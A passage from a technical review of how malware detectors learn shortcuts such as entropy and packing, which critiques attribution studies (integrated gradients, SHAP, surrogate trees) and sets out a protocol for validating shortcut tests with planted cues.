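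The difference of 0.50 between the two kinds of benign donor is more informative, since neither adds malicious content. It could still have two causes, because an encrypted donor has higher entropy than a readable one and also lacks the strings and ordinary code that might make a file look benign. To separate these causes, the experimenter can add a fifth replacement, the low-entropy benign donor with its byte values relabelled, which removes the readable content without changing the entropy. If this donor scored 0.75, the loss of benign content would account for 0.35 of the 0.50 and higher entropy for at most 0.15. This split is approximate, because relabelled bytes are also unlike the detector's training data.

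### A detector that mostly recognised benign apps

*On Benign Features in Malware Detection* (Cao, Badihi and colleagues, 2020) shows that losing benign content can matter a great deal for an Android detector called Drebin. Drebin records which permissions, components and system functions an app uses, then adds up their learned weights. Cao and colleagues trained it on 13,126 apps from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 9,426 from the following two years. It caught 94% of the malware, and 99% of its alarms were correct.

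Cao and colleagues found that the trained model's correct verdicts often depended on features typical of benign apps. Of the 200 most frequent features, 59 came mainly from benign apps. One of these, related to managing accounts so that users don't have to log in again, occurred in 50% of the benign training apps and 2% of the malicious ones. It had the twelfth-highest weight among the benign features. The researchers suggest that malware authors have little reason to include such features, and they describe the model as detecting benign apps more than malware.

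App size may be part of the explanation. The benign apps averaged 9.1 to 13.0 megabytes, depending on the year, and the malicious ones 3.0 to 5.3. Larger apps tend to contain more features of every kind, so some of the "benign" features may only indicate that an app is large. Matching the two classes on size would test this.

Cao and colleagues then reduced the influence of features that were more common in benign apps. They divided each such feature's value by the difference between the numbers of benign and malicious training apps that contained it. The account feature occurred in about 3,150 more benign apps than malicious ones, so its value fell from 1 to about 0.0003, and its rank fell from 12th to 7,716th. Detection barely changed. The detector caught 93% of the malware, and 99% of its alarms were still correct. Ordinary test scores therefore could not show how heavily a detector relied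 on benign features. This reliance matters because added benign content can change a detector's verdict on a malicious file.

The same behaviour could explain many false alarms on packed programs. A detector that passes a file only when it finds familiar benign features would flag a packed benign program because packing had hidden those features, even if high entropy had no effect on its score. The six engines' results fit this explanation as well as they fit a reliance on entropy. Testing the relabelled donor in a benign host could help to decide between the two explanations, since a detector that responds only to the loss of benign content should raise its score nearly as much for relabelled bytes as for encrypted ones.

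## Attribution methods: which bytes and features the detector weighs

Most of the tests so far require the experimenter to choose a possible shortcut in advance, such as entropy or packing. Attribution methods instead take a detector and a file and assign each byte or feature a share of the detector's score. The largest shares may belong to a cue that nobody had thought to test. But every method depends on choices that the detector doesn't determine, and different choices can give quite different shares for the same file.

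### Integrated gradients

The simplest attribution method is the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when one input value changes slightly. It fails where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, so it attributes none of the output to the input. The same problem arises when a detector is almost certain about a file, because small changes hardly move its score.

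Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline, a neutral input that represents the absence of information. If x is the input, x′ the baseline and F the network's score, the share of input value i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the network's input moves in a straight line from the baseline to x. The formula averages the gradient along this path and multiplies the average by the distance value i moves. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the input's attribution is 1, the whole change in output. In practice, 20 to 300 calls to the network are enough to approximate the integral.

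The shares always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, so they depend on the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, such as a black image for an object-recognition network. Programs have no equally obvious baseline, but one could use a file of padding, a file of zeros or a typical benign program. A byte that is the same in the file and the baseline always gets a share of zero, so with a baseline of zeros, a program's zero bytes get no credit.

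For raw-byte detectors, the attribution path runs between the learned vectors that represent the bytes, because there is nothing halfway between two byte values. Nearly all the points on this path correspond to no possible file. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight path is the only one that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so the method still depends on assumptions.

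### From header bytes to file regions

Researchers were applying attribution to raw-byte detectors by 2019. In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) recount that the early studies agreed that the networks focus heavily on a file's metadata but disagreed about whether this was a fault. Demetrio and colleagues (2019) and Bose, Barao and Liu (2020) found useless features that could make a detector less robust, while Coull and Gardner (2019) found that a network could learn relevant locations inside the headers.

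Both views can be right, because a PE file has several headers. It begins with the DOS header, which exists only for compatibility with an obsolete system and reveals almost nothing about the program. The PE header and section table that follow contain information Windows needs to load the program. None of the early studies measured how much of a detector's decision came from the uninformative parts.

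Perasso and colleagues set out to measure it. They chose three regions that should not matter: the DOS header, the overlay and the slack bytes, which are the unused bytes that a compiler leaves between sections for alignment. They compared these with the code, taken as the first section marked executable. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Compute integrated gradients for every byte of a file.
2. Square the values, add them up within each region and divide by the total for the file.
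3. Average each region's share over all the files.
4. Subtract the shares of the three suspect regions from the share of the code.

A positive result means the code received more relevance than the three suspect regions together. The researchers used 210 malicious files, 30 from each of seven families, and 210 benign files from the system folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation. They tested two networks already trained on EMBER: a MalConv that receives the first megabyte of a file, and BBDNN, Coull and Gardner's deeper network, which receives the first 100 KB. The baseline was a file containing only padding, and each calculation used 50 gradients.

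In the table below, the last two columns follow from the published shares by subtraction.

| Network and files | DOS header | Slack | Code | Overlay | Everything else | Code minus suspect regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, benign | 0.0493 | 0.2567 | 0.5388 | 0 | 0.1552 | 0.2328 |
| MalConv, malicious | 0.0705 | 0.0911 | 0.5111 | 0 | 0.3273 | 0.3495 |
| BBDNN, benign | 0.0228 | 0.4082 | 0.4802 | 0 | 0.0888 | 0.0492 |
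| BBDNN, malicious | 0.0273 | 0.1117 | 0.5529 | 0 | 0.3081 | 0.4139 |

Perasso and colleagues give one aggregate score per network, 0.2939 for MalConv and 0.2502 for BBDNN, and describe the two as largely similar. The rows average 0.2912 and 0.2316, and rounding can't explain the difference between the reported and averaged scores for BBDNN. More seriously, the aggregate hides a large difference between the classes. On benign files alone, BBDNN scores about 0.05, because slack receives nearly as much relevance as the code.

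The slack result depends on the baseline. Slack bytes are usually zeros, which differ from the baseline's padding value and so can receive relevance. With a baseline of zeros, those zeros would have received none, and most of the 0.4082 would have disappeared without any change to the detector.

Squaring the values also gives large individual attributions more weight in the shares. A single byte with an attribution of 0.10 counts as much as a hundred bytes with 0.01 each, although the hundred together moved the score ten times as far. Squaring also removes the sign, so the table doesn't show whether slack made files look benign or malicious. This matters for entropy. A network that treated long runs of zeros as evidence of harmless software would respond indirectly to low entropy, but the table would look the same if it treated them as evidence of malware.

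Truncation at least partly explains the zeros in the overlay column. Perasso and colleagues report that 283 of the 420 files were longer than BBDNN's input and 100 were longer than MalConv's, so the networks never received the end of those files, where any overlay would be. MalConv received the other 320 files whole, but some of them may have had no overlay.

The study also doesn't settle the older question about headers. The DOS header received only 2% to 7% of the relevance, but the study groups the PE header and section table with data and resources under "everything else", which received almost a third of the relevance on malicious files. That category may also include some packed code. In a file packed with UPX, the first executable section is normally the empty UPX0, so the packed data in UPX1 wouldn't count as code.

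### Correcting for length

Perasso and colleagues acknowledge that longer sections contribute more to the total. Each byte adds a squared value, which can't be negative, so a region's share tends to grow with its length even if its bytes are no more important than others. If a detector's relevance were scattered at random over a file that was 60% code, the code would receive about 60% of the relevance.

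A simple correction divides a region's share of the relevance by its share of the bytes. A ratio of 1 means the region receives as much relevance as it would if relevance were spread evenly across the bytes. The example below uses BBDNN's published relevance shares for benign files and invented region lengths, for a file that exactly fills a 100,000-byte input.

| Region | Length (bytes) | Share of bytes | Share of relevance | Ratio |
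|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOS header | 64 | 0.064% | 2.28% | 35.6 |
| Slack | 3,000 | 3% | 40.82% | 13.6 |
| Code | 60,000 | 60% | 48.02% | 0.8 |
| Everything else | 36,936 | 36.936% | 8.88% | 0.2 |

Here the code has the largest share of the relevance but less than average per byte, while slack bytes have almost 14 times the average. The DOS header has the highest ratio, which would fit the older findings better than its 2.28% share does. The paper doesn't give the real region lengths, so the true ratios could be quite different. An experimenter should calculate the ratios for each file before averaging, and count only the bytes that reach the network. Ratios for very short regions will vary a lot from file to file.

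Slack length could also explain some of the difference between the classes. A linker rounds each section up to a multiple of a fixed size, often 512 or 4,096 bytes, which leaves slack averaging about half that size, or 256 or 2,048 bytes per section. If Microsoft built its Windows 11 files with the larger size more often than malware authors did, the slack in benign files would receive more total relevance even if every slack byte mattered equally.

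For MalConv, a per-byte average also mixes bytes that the network used with bytes that it discarded. The network keeps only each filter's strongest response, so at any point on the path, at most 64,000 bytes (128 filters of 500 bytes each), or about 6% of a one-megabyte input, can have a nonzero gradient. The selected windows can change along the path, but most of a large file may still receive no relevance.

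### Shapley values and duplicate features

For detectors that use extracted features, the usual attribution method is SHAP, which is based on Shapley values from game theory. SHAP adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much adding each one changes the detector's expected score. A feature's attribution is the average change from adding it, taken over all the orders.

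To calculate an expected score, SHAP has to fill in values for the features not yet added. Interventional SHAP takes these values from other files, which creates the same kind of impossible combinations as shuffling. Conditional SHAP avoids this by averaging only over files that match the features already added, but Mohseni and colleagues prove that it can credit a feature the detector never uses.

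One published example is a detector that uses only byte entropy, although its input also contains a related feature. Suppose this feature is the number of readable strings, and the detector scores one file at 0.9. The detector's average score is 0.5 in both collection A and collection B, but files with the same number of strings as this one average 0.8 in A and 0.3 in B. With two features, the conditional share of the unused one is half the difference between the average for those files and the overall average, which gives 0.15 in A and -0.1 in B.

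| Feature | Conditional SHAP, collection A | Conditional SHAP, collection B | Interventional SHAP, either collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte entropy (used) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Number of strings (never used) | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0 |

Each column adds up to 0.40, the difference between the file's score and the average. The string count appears to push the score up in one collection and down in the other, although the detector ignores it in both. Interventional SHAP correctly assigns it zero, so it is better suited to testing whether a detector relies on a feature, despite the strange files it creates.

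Duplicate features cause a related problem. If m features all reveal the same fact and the detector uses only one, conditional SHAP splits the credit equally among them, so the one in use gets 1/m. Mohseni and colleagues tested this on EMBER by adding exact copies of features. With one copy each of 20 features, the originals' total credit fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5%, close to the predicted half. The copies received 2.262. When the researchers varied the number of copies up to 100 per group, the average loss was 44.6% for LightGBM, a program for building boosted trees. For XGBoost, a similar program, the average was 37.9% and the losses were far less regular. Some groups lost more than 80% of their credit, and others occasionally gained. Adding copies didn't change detection performance.

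They describe the detectors as fixed and blame only the explanations. But they also attribute XGBoost's irregular results to how it chooses between identical features when building trees, which implies that they trained new trees on the enlarged data. Those trees may actually have used the copies. The experiment therefore shows that credit moves when features are duplicated, but not whether the explanations are misleading or the detector itself changed.

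A low rank for an entropy feature is weak evidence that the detector ignores entropy, because the attribution method may split credit between that feature and the byte histogram and string features. As with ablation, it helps to group these features and add up their attribution scores.

### Surrogate trees

Another approach is to imitate the detector with a model that people can read. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduced TRUSTEE, a tool that trains a small decision tree on a larger model's verdicts instead of the true labels. TRUSTEE produces many candidate trees from different samples of the data and selects one that agrees well with the others, so that the explanation depends less on the sample. An analyst can then read the rules near the top of the tree and check whether they make sense.

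The tree explains the model only to the extent that it reproduces the model's verdicts. Jacobs and colleagues measure this as fidelity, the F1 score of the tree's verdicts with the model's verdicts treated as the correct answers.

A tree needs high fidelity to explain a detector, but high fidelity is not enough. In the earlier invented collection of 2,000 files, a compressed-section flag agreed with high entropy in all but 20 cases. A tree that used only the flag would have a fidelity of 0.99 to a detector that used only entropy, but would point to the wrong feature. Overall fidelity can also be high when the tree fails on the files of most interest. If 200 of 10,000 test files are packed benign programs, a tree could disagree with the detector on every one of them and still match 98% of its verdicts.

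### Six mixtures of packed and unpacked files

*Beyond the Wrapper*, by Mohammed and Zhang, combines TRUSTEE with controlled training sets. The files came from Aghakhani and colleagues' wild dataset, which has no unpacked malware. Each of six mixtures contained 8,792 files. Half were packed malware and half were benign, and between 0% and 100% of the benign files were packed. For each mixture, the researchers drew five samples, trained a neural network called TabNet on each and extracted a tree. They then examined the files to identify what the most important features were.

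| Packed share of benign files | Unpacked benign | Packed benign | Packed malicious | Leading feature in the trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,396 | 0 | 4,396 | The string "QQSV" in four runs, an instruction sequence in one |
| 20% | 3,517 | 879 | 4,396 | Certificate fragments |
| 40% | 2,637 | 1,758 | 4,396 | Certificate fragments in all five runs |
| 60% | 1,758 | 2,637 | 4,396 | Certificate fragments |
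| 80% | 879 | 3,517 | 4,396 | Certificate fragments in four runs, part of a web address in one |
| 100% | 0 | 4,396 | 4,396 | Certificate fragments |

The first mixture should favour an entropy shortcut more than any other mixture would, because all the malware and none of the benign software is packed. Yet the maximum entropy of a file's sections was among the top three features in only two of the five runs, ranking third both times with 14.8% and 16.2% of the total importance. "QQSV" ranked first in four runs, with between 42.6% and 52.7%.

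The bytes that spell "QQSV" are four machine instructions that save values at the start of a function, and Mohammed and Zhang trace them to Microsoft's compiler. The sequence occurs in 3,018 of the 4,396 unpacked benign programs and in 339 of the packed malicious ones in the first run. Packing hides such code, so a file without the sequence is probably packed. Flagging every file without it would give a balanced accuracy of about 80%. The sequence therefore gives the tree a proxy for packing that doesn't measure entropy.

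Once the benign class included packed files, fragments of digital certificates became the leading features. One of the most frequent is the byte sequence 01 05 05 07 03 08, the end of a standard code that marks a certificate as suitable for time-stamping. In the first run of the 40% mixture, it occurs in 67% of the packed benign files, 61% of the unpacked benign files and 4% of the malware. Flagging every file without it as malware would again give a balanced accuracy of about 80%.

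The detector had replaced one shortcut with another of about the same strength. A program's digital signature sits outside its sections, and packed benign programs in this collection contain certificates about as often as unpacked ones, so changing the packing rates doesn't remove this cue. A certificate is some evidence that a program is legitimate, but a detector that recognises six bytes hasn't checked that the signature is valid.

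The switch in the trees may still exaggerate the change in the detectors, because certificates were just as available in the first mixture. If they were as common among all the unpacked benign programs as in the later sample, the certificate rule would have had a balanced accuracy of about 79% in the first mixture, against 80% for "QQSV". A decision tree puts the slightly better feature at the top and may then gain little from the other. TabNet could have been using both cues from the start.

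The five runs of the first mixture are also not fully independent. The collection contains only 4,396 unpacked benign programs, so every run used the same ones, and only the malware changed. Agreement between these runs is therefore weaker evidence of stability than agreement between five separate samples would be.

Mohammed and Zhang conclude that 85% to 90% of the important features had nothing to do with malicious behaviour. This figure depends on how they sorted the features by hand, and the boundary they drew is hard to defend. They classify "QQSV", a sequence of four instructions, as a compiler artifact, but treat other short instruction sequences as signs of behaviour. Such sequences make up seven of the 15 entries in the published top-three lists for the 80% mixture. Few people would call a jump followed by a move and two pushes malicious in itself, so the share of meaningful features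 could be even lower than they estimate.

They repeated the experiment with XGBoost to check whether the pattern depended on the model. In the first mixture, the published leading features and importance values for XGBoost match TabNet's to three decimal places in all five runs. Two such different models are unlikely to produce the same numbers, so this is probably a copying error. In the other five mixtures, where the models can be compared, certificate fragments ranked first in most of the XGBoost runs too. Entropy and section features appeared more regularly once most of the benign files were packed, but never ranked first.

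### A single feature that keeps changing

A smaller experiment on EMBER also used XGBoost. In each of three published runs, one feature accounts for most or all of the tree's importance, but the feature differs from run to run.

| Run | Feature | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | byteentropy_77 | 1.000 |
| 2 | imports_USER32.dll_18=GetDC | 1.000 |
| 3 | strings_urls | 0.775 |
| 3 | histogram_131 | 0.225 |

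Mohammed and Zhang take this as evidence that the classifier depends on a single highly informative feature. An importance of 1 means that every split in the surrogate tree uses the same feature. This is evidence about the detector only to the extent that the tree matches the detector's predictions, and the paper doesn't report this fidelity for any of its trees.

The trees were probably poor imitations of the XGBoost detectors, each built on whichever weak feature happened to stand out in its sample. The detectors were more than 95% accurate, so a tree that agreed with one of them on 95% of files would have to be at least 90% accurate itself, using one feature. A feature that predictive should have appeared in the other runs too.

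The feature names raise further doubts. Elastic distributes EMBER as raw records and notes that researchers can convert them to numbers in their own way. The standard conversion hashes function names, so it wouldn't produce a feature called "18=GetDC". That name seems to mean that GetDC is at position 18 in the raw list of functions a program imports from a Windows library. This would be a bad feature, because reordering the list could change it without changing what the program can do. In a sample record that Endgame published with the dataset, the program imports GetDC as the 47th function in the list, so the feature would be false for it.

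The same record helps to identify "byteentropy_77". It lists the byte-entropy histogram as 256 counts in 16 rows of 16, starting with the lowest entropy. Counting from 0, entry 77 is in the fifth row, which covers entropies from 2.0 to 2.5 bits. In the sample record, the counts in this row add up to 2,048, exactly one window, and 1,774 of those bytes fall in the lowest range of values. The entropy over the 16 ranges is 1.05 bits out of a possible 4, or about 2.1 on the usual 8-bit scale. This is within the row's range, which confirms the order of the rows. Entry 77 counts the bytes in this row with values from 208 to 223, and its count in the sample is three.

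If Mohammed and Zhang kept this order, their leading "entropy" feature, entry 77, counts a few uncommon bytes in stretches that are mostly small values or zeros. This fits poorly with their explanation that byte-entropy features capture randomness and are strongly associated with packing, because random data fall in the last row, entries 240 to 255. Packing could still affect entry 77 indirectly, by removing low-entropy stretches from a file, but that explanation would need a separate test.

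The sample record also shows that a benign program can have high entropy. The program is about 3.1 million bytes, and 2,910 of its 3,028 windows, or 96%, fall in the top entropy row.

Mohammed and Zhang trained a new detector for every run, so the instability could come from the detectors, the trees, or both. An experimenter could test the trees alone by extracting several from one fixed detector. If the leading feature still changes, the trees are unstable. Reporting fidelity separately for packed and unpacked files of each class would show where the trees fail. The experimenter could also overwrite entry 77 in the feature vectors and count how many of the detector's verdicts change. If hardly any do, the detector doesn't depend on that entry, even if the tree uses it.

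### Entropy has no location in the file

Even a faithful attribution method can't single out entropy in a raw file, because entropy is a property of many bytes together. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the general difficulty of dividing credit among inputs that act jointly with a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients assign all the credit to the first number, while Shapley values assign half to each. They call preferring one answer to the other somewhat subjective.

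Two detectors can produce identical attribution maps even when only one of them measures entropy. In an invented example, one detector returns the entropy of a 256-byte window, and the other counts the nonzero bytes and multiplies the count by 8/255. Both score 0 on a baseline window of zeros and 8 on a window in which every value from 0 to 255 occurs once. The 255 nonzero bytes are interchangeable in both detectors, so Shapley values give each of them 8/255, or about 0.031, in both maps.

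The experimenter can tell the two detectors apart by filling the window with one repeated nonzero value. The entropy detector's score then falls to 0, while the other detector's score stays at about 8.

Attribution is most useful for choosing such interventions. To follow up the slack result, an experimenter could fill the slack in benign files with a different constant, which leaves its local entropy at zero, and compare the effect with that of random filler. To follow up the certificate result, they could score benign programs with and without their signatures, since most of the file, and usually most of its entropy, stays the same. For a raw-byte detector, they could relabel the byte values in the regions with the highest relevance per byte. If the score stays the same, the detector didn't need the original content of those regions, and entropy may still explain their relevance. If the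 score changes, content is the more likely explanation, although the unfamiliar bytes could also have caused the change.

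## Checking the tests against known answers

Two shortcut tests can give different results for the same detector, and for an ordinary detector nobody knows which is right. Researchers can check a test by planting a shortcut in the training data for some detectors and leaving it out for others. They then run the test on all the detectors and compare its results with the known answers. Most published experiments use images or sound, but the design also suits malware.

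### Planting an entropy shortcut

An experimenter can plant an entropy shortcut by choosing or editing the training files. The first method draws files from a large collection so that most of the malicious ones have high entropy and most of the benign ones don't. These files are all real, but the two groups also differ in other features that correlate with entropy, such as packers and missing imports. The second method appends a fixed-length block of filler to every training file, with random bytes for high entropy or repetitive bytes for low. The filler is unrelated to what the program does, so the experimenter knows exactly what the shortcut is, but the files look less natural. The detector's input must also include the end of the file, which MalwareFormer's often doesn't.

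Let q be the share of files in each class whose filler matches the label, meaning random filler for malware and repetitive filler for benign files. With equal numbers of both classes, a rule that uses only the filler has accuracy q. The filler fully determines the label at q = 1 and is unrelated to it at q = 0.5. Intermediate values, such as 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, should produce detectors that rely partly on the filler. The 2020 experiment with swapped packers had, in effect, a planted shortcut with q = 1.

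Image researchers use similar scales. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the cue is a coloured patch, a background or a tint, and it matches the object's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. With ten classes, a random cue would match 10% of the time. One set of 5,000 test images keeps the training correlation and another assigns the cue at random. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network trained on pictures of dogs, some with a patch. As the share of dogs with the patch rose, the network made more mistakes on ships with the patch and on dogs without it. The malware equivalents would be high-entropy benign files and low-entropy malware.

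### Planted cues that a model ignores

The value of q describes the data, but a detector trained on it may still ignore the cue. Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026) showed this for detectors of synthetic speech in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*. They altered all the genuine recordings in the training data, for example by adding noise. In the test data, they altered either the genuine recordings or the fake ones. The table gives the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal.

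| Planted change | Statistical model, same class altered | Statistical model, other class altered | Neural network, same class altered | Neural network, other class altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 0.00% | 99.98% | 0.22% | 99.82% |
| MP3 compression | 0.00% | 99.99% | 0.88% | 35.96% |
| μ-law compression | 0.41% | 78.79% | 1.98% | 2.26% |
| Equalised loudness | 7.61% | 8.44% | 2.20% | 7.79% |

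Both models relied almost entirely on noise. The statistical model also relied heavily on μ-law compression, an old telephone format, but the neural network hardly used it. If an experimenter labelled the network "reliant" on μ-law compression because of its training data, a shortcut test that correctly found almost no reliance would seem to have missed it.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, therefore checked whether their networks, which sorted sound clips into five classes, had learned each planted shortcut. For each class, they built one dataset in which every clip of that class also contained a second sound, such as laughter with applause, and another in which none did. They counted the shortcut as learned if the network did significantly better on test clips with the second sound than on clips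 without it. Four of the five shortcuts met this criterion, but the ticking clock added to barking dogs made no significant difference (p = 0.433).

But the clips with and without the second sound are different recordings, so one set may be easier. The clean twin can correct for this because it could not have learned the shortcut. The last column below subtracts the clean twin's gain from the other network's gain.

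| Class and second sound | Gain in recall from the second sound, shortcut-trained | Same gain, clean-trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.075 | −0.098 | 0.173 |
| Bird, wind | 0.176 | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| Car, male speech | 0.130 | 0.006 | 0.124 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.268 | 0.000 | 0.268 |
| Dog, clock | −0.006 | −0.035 | 0.029 |

Nearly half of the apparent effect for birds also occurs in the clean network. Correcting for the clean network's results makes applause look like a stronger shortcut. The recall figures have margins of error of about 0.04 to 0.08, so the exact order is uncertain, but the correction is large enough to matter. Packed and unpacked malware also differ in how hard they are to detect, and a clean detector can control for that difference in the same way.

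In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) label each model by how it responds to a planted cue. They take inputs that lack the cue and that the model doesn't assign to the cue's class, add the cue, and measure the share that the model now assigns to that class. They call a model spurious if this share is above 0.85 and normal if it is below 0.1 for every cue. To label a malware detector this way, one would take benign files that contain repetitive filler and that the detector classifies as benign, replace the filler with random bytes, and count how many it now flags. Detectors that fall between the two cut-offs are useful for checking whether a test correctly ranks detectors by how much they rely on the cue.

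Because this label comes from a perturbation, using it to validate a perturbation test that swaps the same filler would be circular. The test being validated needs to make different edits.

### Why balanced data may not be clean

The comparison also needs detectors that don't use entropy, and balancing whole-file entropy between the classes isn't enough to produce them. Local entropy, file size and the choice of packer can still separate the classes. A detector that recognises the packer can even still use whole-file entropy, if high entropy is more common in malware for one packer and in benign programs for another.

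Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found a similar problem in classifiers that detect malicious instructions to language models, using data from 18 collections. One classifier had an AUC of 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, but it fell to 0.912 when Fomin withheld each collection in turn from training. Balancing the classes did not eliminate the drop. Even in the five collections that contained both classes in reasonable proportions, accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 percentage points. Another classifier identified which collection a text came from 96.6% of the time, so the texts contained features of their source that a detector could learn in addition to signs of malice.

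Unplanned cues can also turn up in a deliberately clean dataset. Bolaños and colleagues found that their clean applause network seemed to respond to crowd noise, which the labels confirmed for 21 of the 30 clips. Before planting their own cue, Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, trimmed the silence from the ends of speech recordings because earlier work had shown that its length alone could predict the label with up to 85% accuracy.

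For malware, the experimenter can train small baseline models on the balanced files using local entropy, size and packer, first separately and then together. If any baseline does clearly better than guessing, the data still contain a usable cue. A baseline that performs at chance is evidence against such a cue but doesn't rule one out, so the finished detectors also need a perturbation check, with a sham edit for comparison.

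### A step-by-step protocol

The validation needs two people, because an analyst who knows which detectors have the shortcut may read ambiguous results accordingly.

1. Choose several values of q, including 0.5 and 1, and set aside test files with no near-duplicates in the training data.
2. At each value, train at least ten detectors from different random starting values and different samples of files.
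3. Train another ten with a planted cue unrelated to entropy, such as file size. An entropy test should not flag these.
4. Measure how strongly each detector responds to the planted cue, and label it reliant, clean or intermediate using cut-offs fixed beforehand.
5. Choose the shortcut test's settings and threshold on a separate pilot group of detectors, and write them down.
6. Give the main group code numbers. The analyst, who doesn't have the key, runs the test and records a score and a verdict for each detector.
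7. Open the key and count the misses and false alarms.

To check whether a test ranks detectors correctly, the experimenter takes every pair of detectors that clearly differ in how much they rely on the shortcut and counts how often the more reliant one has the higher test score. Random guessing would rank about half the pairs correctly.

Suppose the test flags 16 of 20 detectors known to rely on entropy and 3 of 20 known not to. Its miss rate is 20% and its false alarm rate is 15%. If only a quarter of the detectors that people test in practice rely on entropy, 64% of the positive results will be correct. These error rates are also uncertain because each comes from only 20 detectors. Even if the test raised no false alarms on 20 detectors, its true false alarm rate could be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence.

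### How many files a paired test needs

The analyst also needs enough test files for each detector. Suppose the analyst edits every file, compares the verdicts before and after, and wants to detect a rise of five percentage points in the share of flagged files. Let u be the share of files that the detector flags only after the edit, and v the share that it flags only before. The rise is u − v, and the share of files whose verdict changes is u + v.

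McNemar's test checks whether the changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain. The number of files it needs is approximately

n = [1.96 √(u + v) + 0.842 √(u + v − (u − v)²)]² / (u − v)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 raises that chance to 90%.

| Newly flagged (u) | Newly passed (v) | Files for an 80% chance | Files for a 90% chance |
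|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 155 | 206 |
| 7.5% | 2.5% | 312 | 417 |
| 12.5% | 7.5% | 626 | 837 |

The rise is five points in every row, but the test requires four times as many files when many verdicts change in both directions. A pilot run can estimate u + v. Without pairing, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would require 686 original files and edited versions of 686 other files.

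The formula assumes that the files are independent, but malware files from the same family seldom are. If the files come in families of ten and the changes within a family have a correlation of 0.2, the required number of files grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, from 312 to 874. Adding files doesn't make up for too few training runs, because testing one detector on 874 files measures its behaviour precisely but doesn't show whether another training run would produce the same behaviour. In a real experiment, the "before" copy should be the sham-edited file, and the calculation stays the same.

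### Do explanations reveal unknown shortcuts?

Adebayo and colleagues used planted cues to test attribution and other explanation methods. They trained networks on two medical tasks and on dog breeds, with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background as the cue. On hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children before puberty. They then compared the attribution maps using a similarity score, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The ranges below cover four attribution methods.

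| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, against a map that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Spurious against normal network, both on untagged images | 0.35–0.75 | 0.39–0.64 |
| Normal network on tagged images, against a map that marks only the tag | 0.46–0.61 | 0.73–0.81 |

The methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but also when it didn't, especially in images of dogs. An analyst who expects a model to rely on a cue may therefore see evidence of this in a model that doesn't. The background blur was hard to detect even for an analyst who knew about it. Entropy is probably more like the blur than the tag, because it is also a property of a whole region.

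The middle row represents an analyst who doesn't know about the tag and has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would give no warning of the tag. But three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.42 in this row, which is weak similarity on their scale, so the maps did differ. Maps from two normal networks trained from different starting values might differ just as much. Without that comparison, the scores can't show whether the maps would warn the analyst.

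Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who didn't know that shortcuts were possible, no type of explanation led them to clearly reject the spurious networks. Among those who did know, only the group using concept activation, which measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names in advance, rejected them, with a median rating of 2. The same group rated the normal networks only 3, whereas uninformed users of the method rated them 4, so knowing about shortcuts seems to have made people more suspicious of both kinds of network.

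Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain the information even if people can't see it. For each planted cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean networks to recognise simple shapes. They then trained a second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and tested whether it could tell the two kinds apart using explanations from the other 60 networks. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

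With attribution maps, the classifier was 72% to 83% accurate on one dataset and 99% to 100% on the other. On the second dataset, it was still at least 98% accurate for images that lacked the cue and came from unrelated classes, where a person would have no obvious sign to look for. This partly answers the objection to attribution. However, the classifier had learned from 140 networks with known answers for that cue, so the cue was unknown only to a human reader. Repeating the experiment with malware detectors would take little compute for decision trees and much more for a large transformer.

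Bolaños and colleagues tried to make such information readable. Their method kept the parts of each clip that mattered most to the network, had six audio-language models describe them, and listed the descriptions that recurred. It clearly identified three of the four learned shortcuts but described the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound". It named no planted cue for the five clean networks or for the one that had ignored the clock. These results are good, but with six negative cases the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 39%. Malware researchers would also need another way to describe the evidence, because compressed bytes can't be described with a familiar word like "laughter".

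### Shortcut or ordinary domain shift?

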